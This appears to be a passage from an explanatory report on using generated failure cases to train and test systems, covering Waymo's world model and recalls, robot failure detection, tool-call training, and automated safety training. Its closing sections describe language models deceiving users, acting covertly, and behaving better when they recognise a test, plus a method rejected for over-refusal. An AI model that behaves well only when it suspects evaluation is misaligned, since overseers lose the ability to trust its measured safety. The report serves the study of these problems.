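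The test was open-loop, meaning that UniAD's plan never changed the next frame. UniAD planned a path from recorded video, and the evaluation checked whether that path ran into another road user's recorded position. The test therefore can't show whether UniAD would recover after drifting out of its lane. Delphi can't easily generate frames that depend on the plan, because it needs the layout of every frame in advance. For the same reason, it changes only appearances. It can turn a sunny street with a half-hidden pedestrian into a rainy one, but it can't by itself add a pedestrian behind a van where the recording has none.

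### The Waymo World Model

The world model that Waymo announced in February 2026 has fewer of these restrictions. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. The earlier training on varied videos lets it generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The announcement shows an elephant in the road, a tornado, and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

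Engineers can also change the car's route in a recorded drive, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going instead of yielding. Gaussian splatting breaks down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one. The world model fills in the unseen surfaces, but what it generates behind a parked van could determine whether the simulated car hits someone. The generated lidar data is even harder to verify for scenes the fleet has never encountered, since there are no real scans to compare it with.

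Waymo says the simulations are meant to "prepare" its driving software for rare situations and to create a more rigorous safety benchmark. The benchmark is for testing, but "prepare" could mean training, testing followed by manual fixes, or both. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the simulations as worlds for the software to train on, which goes a little further than Waymo's own wording. The distinction matters because an unrealistic test scene may waste engineers' time or give false reassurance, while an unrealistic training scene changes how the car drives.

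The announcement includes no benchmark results. It doesn't report how often simulated and real drives end the same way, or whether the software failed less often on real roads after using the simulator. The videos show that the model can produce striking scenes, but the company chose these examples.

### Floods and roadworks in service

Recall reports from the same year show which kinds of hazards still caused problems on real roads. US manufacturers file these reports with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, which publishes them.

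On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. In its recall letter, NHTSA (2026) says the software may let a vehicle slow down and then enter standing water on roads with higher speed limits. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when they could drive. In May it was still working on a final remedy.

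The software detected the water, so a better flood detector wouldn't have been enough. Training examples for this failure would need to show the correct response, which was to stop, and tests would need to check what the car does after it detects water.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 times that one drove into a freeway construction zone. Six were in Phoenix in April, when vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, when vehicles drove between the cones closing a lane. In the Bay Area, the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Unlike seven separate human mistakes, these seven events show a shared failure mode, because every vehicle with the same software is likely to respond in the same way to the same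 roadworks.

By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had new software that was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down inside them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November three vehicles entered an active closure on Highway 101, and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents followed corrective actions taken after the May incidents. The November closures may have differed from the earlier ones, so the new incidents don't prove that the June update failed on the cases it targeted.

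Waymo filed two more recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the vehicle followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Only a generated sequence, not a single frame, could reproduce this failure, because the software has to keep track of an officer who is out of view.

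The recall reports on flooding and construction zones don't mention the world model, so they aren't evidence for or against it. They are also weak evidence about overall safety, since they don't give the number of miles driven. But water on the road and traffic cones are far more common than elephants, and both still caused failures in 2026. A team that can generate almost any scene would do well to start with the hazards in its own incident records.

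### FailureGen and recorded robot failures

Robot developers have a similar shortage of failures, because producing each one takes a robot, an operator and a set-up that may be hard to repeat. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform that would store each failure, generate similar or harder cases, and retrain and retest the policy. Real robots would remain the final test. As of July 2026, an early version of the platform could run one task in a simulator and record the results.

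*FailureGen* goes further, though it trains a failure detector, not the policy that controls the robot. In the main experiment, a two-armed robot picks up a reel, passes it from one gripper to the other and puts it on a stack. The developers had 80 recordings: 45 successes, 12 missed pickups, 13 slips during pickup and 10 drops during the handover.

They first adapted Cosmos, a pretrained world model from NVIDIA, to 66 of these recordings, including failures. In half of this training, the model produced video from the robot's motion, and in the other half it produced motion from video, so that it would link each visible change to a movement. They then paired each of 27 failures, called donors, with two successful recordings, called hosts. For each pair, they gave the model the host's first image and a sequence of motions in which the donor's failed movement replaced part of the host's. Using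 two random starts per pair, they generated 108 clips of about three seconds each.

In one donor recording, the reel falls outside the bin. The host has a different reel in a different position, and in the generated clip that reel falls onto the table.

A transferred motion may have a different outcome in its new scene, so a group of vision-language models relabelled every clip according to what it showed. People then checked the results and removed clips with visible flaws. Of the 108 clips, 75 showed a usable failure, which was the intended one in 69 clips and a different one in 6. If every clip had kept its donor's label, between 6 and 39 labels would have been wrong.

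The detector then trained on the 66 real recordings, with or without the 75 clips. The test used 74 real recordings from a separate session, which contained 36 failures. In the table, the balance is the ratio of moments without a failure to moments with one.

| Training data | Balance | Training steps | Failures found | Average precision | Clean recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
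| None for this task | – | – | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| Real | 1 | 135 | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real | 5 | 400 | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 1 | 295 | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The detector trained with generated clips found more failures and raised fewer false alarms, so the gain can't come from a lower threshold alone. It also used fewer training steps than the better of the two detectors trained only on real data. Every labelled moment in the generated clips showed a failure, so the detector could have learned to treat artefacts of generation as signs of failure. That wouldn't have helped on real recordings, so it probably learned something about the failures themselves.

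The numbers are small, however. Even if the new detector found every failure the old one did plus five more, a five-to-zero split would occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. The two rows for real data used the same recordings, yet they differ by seven failures, more than the gain from the generated clips. Some other balance or training length might have closed the gap. The developers also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms. They scored every detector on the same final set, but such changes can favour the detector whose false alarms prompted them.

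A second experiment used three other tasks and two sizes of a vision-language model, which had to judge whether each recording showed a success or a failure:

| Task | Smaller model, real only | With generated clips | Larger model, real only | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a box | 94.1% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Put tubes in a rack | 58.5% | 58.5% | 49.6% | 54.1% |
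| Put a can in a drawer | 84.4% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

The gain was largest on the drawer task. Accuracy stayed low on the rack task, which needs the most precision. A tube that misses its slot by a few millimetres changes little in the image, so the world model may not generate such failures accurately, or the models may not be able to detect them. The developers chose these three tasks after an initial screening, so the average gain might be smaller on other tasks.

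Training a policy on such clips would be harder, because they show what went wrong but not what the robot should have done. Dream2Fix, another 2026 method that *FailureGen* describes, tries to supply the corrections. It alters a robot's actions, generates the outcomes with a world model, and uses several verifiers to build examples of how to recover. DreamGen (2025) and VLAW (2026) use generated experience to improve policies directly. For policies, the most relevant evidence is still a trial on a real robot, such as the earlier book-stacking test of MobileVISTA.

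## Generated failures in language model training

When the target model works with text, a second language model can describe a failure in words, write new examples of it and often check the answers. Suppose a travel assistant has to turn requests into function calls. Asked for "a hotel in Lyon next Tuesday", it enters the word "Tuesday" where the booking function needs a date. The loop for this invented assistant looks like this:

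1. Collect requests that the assistant gets wrong.
2. Group them by cause. This one belongs with other errors about relative dates.
3. Have a language model write new requests of the same kind, such as a rental car for the day after tomorrow.
4. Verify the answers. A short program can work out the correct date.
5. Retrain the assistant and test it on real requests.

The fourth step is easier here than for images because code can check many of the answers. Safety training uses the same loop but has to rely more on other models to grade replies, because no program can decide whether a reply is honest.

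### Expanding failed tool calls

*LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) built such a loop for tool calls, in which a model chooses a function from a list and fills in its arguments. The loop trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote the new examples and judged the answers. The starting data was also synthetic and consisted of 28,000 tool calls from conversations between simulated users, assistants and tools.

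They trained the target by reinforcement learning. For each request, it produces several answers, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its call matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the example has no effect. The most useful examples are therefore the ones the model gets right only some of the time.

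After each round, the retrained model answers every training example again. If its answer differs from the label, Qwen3-32B compares the two and returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong | The example becomes an error seed |
| Only the label is wrong | The model's answer replaces the label, and the example becomes an error seed |
| Both are acceptable | The example stays only if the model was unsure |
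| Both are wrong | The example is dropped |

Qwen3-32B then receives each seed with the conversation, the right call, the wrong call and an explanation of the error. It writes four new examples that pose the same difficulty in different situations. Fixed rules check their format, and Qwen3-32B checks their meaning. In the second round, these variants made up 36% of the 18,304 training examples and the seeds 10%. The rest were examples the model was unsure about and original examples it hadn't yet seen.

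On BFCL-v3, a standard test of tool calls, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.9% over four rounds, above Qwen3-32B's 69.3%. But the first round, which used only the original data, raised it to 71.2%, so the failure-directed rounds account for 3.7 of the 9.7 points. Training on the original data alone stopped helping by the second round and lowered accuracy after the third, so extra training time doesn't explain those 3.7 points.

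Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Training data | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.00% | 74.34% |
| Failed examples repeated instead of variants | 72.38% | 73.43% |
| More examples on which the model was unsure, instead of variants | 72.50% | 73.28% |
| No variants | 71.50% | 73.12% |
| No label checking | 71.30% | 72.61% |

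Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing failed examples unchanged brings little benefit, but the table supports this only weakly. In round 2, repeating the failures raised accuracy by 0.9 points over leaving the variants out, and writing new variants added another 0.6. In round 3, the same two steps added 0.3 and 0.9 points. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, and differences this small could be noise. It reports a clearer advantage for variants on the requests the model had originally failed.

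Label checking had the largest effect. Without it, the second round gained only 0.1 points over the first. Filtering helped little in the camouflage and lipstick experiments, but this experiment selected failures, which tend to include more wrong labels.

The repair also made the model better at recognising when no available function fits a request, raising its score from 78.7% to 87.7%. But on requests for which a suitable function does exist, its score fell from 77.8% to 61.1%. The percentages in that category are consistent with as few as 18 test cases, so the drop may amount to three more errors. Still, both changes would occur if the model had become more reluctant to call functions.

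### Learning which failure modes to use

*LoopTool* expands every error seed, but some failures may be more useful than others. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small network to choose among failures. The target model was RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither.

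Llama 4 Scout wrote second sentences to fit a given first sentence and label. Kazoom and colleagues kept the examples that the classifier got wrong but that three other language models all labeled as intended. They then grouped these failures into clusters. For each cluster, the small network receives a summary $z$, which includes the cluster's size, the classifier's average loss and uncertainty on it, and how much it differs from previously chosen clusters. The network outputs a probability of using that cluster for retraining.

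This is a contextual bandit, a procedure that chooses among options from a description of each and learns from the reward that follows. After retraining, the reward is

$$G = \Delta_{\text{hard}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{hard}}$ is the gain on difficult validation examples, $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is any loss on ordinary ones, and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the share of the data budget used. A reward above the recent average makes the network more likely to choose similar clusters again. Because the classifier is retrained only once per round, every chosen cluster gets the same reward. A useless cluster that happens to be chosen along with a useful one gets credit too, and only further rounds can separate them.

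The table compares this choice with simpler ones on three sets of human-written test sentences.

| Training data | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| 685,000 undirected generated examples | 89.42% | 77.07% | 57.61% |
| Randomly chosen clusters | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| Clusters chosen by the bandit | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |

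The bandit outperformed selecting the examples with the highest loss by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Selecting by loss may work poorly because it also favours redundant or mislabelled examples.

Some details make the size of the gains uncertain. Accuracy on MultiNLI after training on simple paraphrases is 50.01% in one table and 68.42% in another. If the second figure is right, paraphrasing alone accounts for 13.8 points of the 17.3-point gain. Kazoom and colleagues describe the mixture both as four generated examples for each original and as four originals for each generated example. They also chose the number of judges by accuracy on the SNLI test set.

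### Variants that show where a correction stops

A model can learn a correction too broadly. If every new example about dates needs a calendar date, the travel assistant may start changing the name of a restaurant called "Tuesday". *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* introduces Forge, a method that generates counterexamples to prevent this. In the paper's main experiments, Forge uses the training examples to find where the target model's written instructions fail, then improves those instructions without changing the model's weights.

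Forge first records each failure under a general description. In one test, an assistant had to follow every classical artist with enough followers in a music app, but it read only the first page of results and missed one. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests because it again stopped at the first page. Forge stored both failures under "incomplete paginated search", which lets it generate new examples set in other apps.

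It then writes four kinds of variant. In one recorded case, the question asked which actor played Marty McFly. The target model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". The variants were:

- a question about another actor that also requires a full name
- a question about an actress for which the professional name is correct
- the original clues, with the question changed to ask for the professional name
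- a question that requires a full name and adds several people with similar names as distractions

The second and third variants show when the correction should not apply, as do the generated vans with nobody behind them. The case also shows how a loop can fit a model to a benchmark's conventions. Most people who asked who played Marty McFly would accept "Michael J. Fox", so this failure may hardly exist outside the test.

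With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 55.66 to 72.18. Three other methods of improving instructions, MIPROv2, GEPA and ACE, reached 63.36, 65.33 and 67.26. Adding Forge's parts one at a time shows how much depended on aiming the examples:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 55.66 |
| Search for better instructions | 64.17 |
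| Plus examples generated from random training cases | 62.38 |
| Plus failure descriptions | 68.24 |
| Plus the four kinds of variant | 72.18 |

Generating examples without a target gave slightly worse results than generating none. Forge accepted only 22 to 93 new examples for each of the four benchmarks with published counts.

A further experiment used the examples to retrain the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on questions that require several sources, from 69% to 73% on financial terms and from 43% to 51% on legal judgments. The comparison was with the original data alone, so it doesn't show whether undirected examples would have done as well. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test cases per task, so any one of these gains could be chance.

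### Generated data in safety training

Researchers also use generated examples to reduce harmful or dishonest behaviour. Two studies from 2022 are early versions of the loop. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to detect when a story continuation describes an injury. They had people search for injuries it missed, then retrained it on those examples. People could still find misses afterwards, but each took them 44 minutes on average instead of 20.

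In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated much more of the work. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. Each method had to retrain a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters in about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or have a stronger model write the training examples.

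Nearly all of the 1,601 proposed methods used generated data. Templates supplied examples in 94% of them, public datasets in 88% and the target model's own outputs in 74%. One method targeted deception in a model that could correctly name the capital of Australia but would repeat a false capital if the prompt contained one. It created pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true claim and the other a false one. The model had to confirm the first and correct the second, so it couldn't succeed by rejecting every claim in a prompt. Other examples contained harmless formatting instructions that the model still had to follow.

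The training technique seems to have mattered more than the generated data. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. When methods could use any generated data but only ordinary fine-tuning, the best one closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one more training technique, which keeps the model's output close to that of a frozen copy, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

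### Testing whether safety gains carry over

The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each failure. Their score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Closing 90%, 40% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks gives a score of $(0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 33\%$, while closing 90%, 90% and 0% gives zero.

Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, a tool in which a language model invents new scenarios and holds conversations with the target. For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. In the Petri audits, the selected methods reduced almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns.

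By contrast, optimising a single benchmark produced little or no improvement on others. One team of agents closed 70.9% of the gap on a benchmark that tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in the data it processes. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the changes were −11.9% and 2.0%. This is the same pattern as a detector that improves only on one generator's images. Three teams that each optimised one benchmark on refusing harmful requests also saw almost no average gain on the others.

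Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always bring further benefit. On Petri's 1-to-10 scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

However, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the automatic check did not flag it, but drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance.

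In a later experiment, agents reduced ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0 but was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, which is equivalent to lowering a detector's threshold.

### Scenarios that look like tests

Artefacts in generated images are usually flaws in texture. The content of a generated scenario can also reveal that it was generated. For example, an assistant may find a folder of incriminating emails within minutes of starting work at a company that doesn't seem to exist. A capable model may infer that someone is testing it, and training may then teach it to behave well in situations that look like tests.

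Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of tempting situations when it takes them to be real and in 1% when it takes them for tests. These rates, like the rest of the example, are invented. If it recognises 90% of generated scenarios as tests, its measured rate of deception is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its rate in deployment is

$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 20\% = 19.05\%.$$

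More scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at separating the two, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

There is also evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that recognising tests explained part of the improvement.

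Chen and colleagues' results are somewhat more reassuring. When their agents trained the larger models, an automatic check rejected any method that made the model more likely to mention being tested. The winning methods passed, so their gains didn't come with more mentions of testing. However, the check covers only what a model writes, so a model that learned to recognise tests without saying so would also pass. The two untrained models almost never mentioned a test, whether or not they could recognise one, scoring 1.000 and 1.002 on a scale that starts at 1.

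Showing the generator real examples is one way to make its output more realistic. When Kazoom and colleagues added human-written sentence pairs to the generator's prompt, the retrained classifier's accuracy on SNLI rose from 88.18% to 92.60%. But the generated sentences were about 98 to 100 characters long, compared with 37 or 38 for the human-written ones in SNLI, so a classifier could identify most of them by length alone. The retrained classifier learned more than sentence length, since it improved on human-written test sentences, though some of its improvement on ANLI and MultiNLI, whose sentences are longer than SNLI's, may come from training on longer sentences.

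Chen and colleagues suggest turning transcripts of newly discovered failures into realistic tests that the target model can't easily recognise as tests, but they have not yet tried this. Like editing a real street photograph instead of generating the whole scene, this would preserve the untidy details of real requests. However, as with recorded drives, a recorded conversation can test only the model's next reply, and a generator has to write the rest of the conversation.
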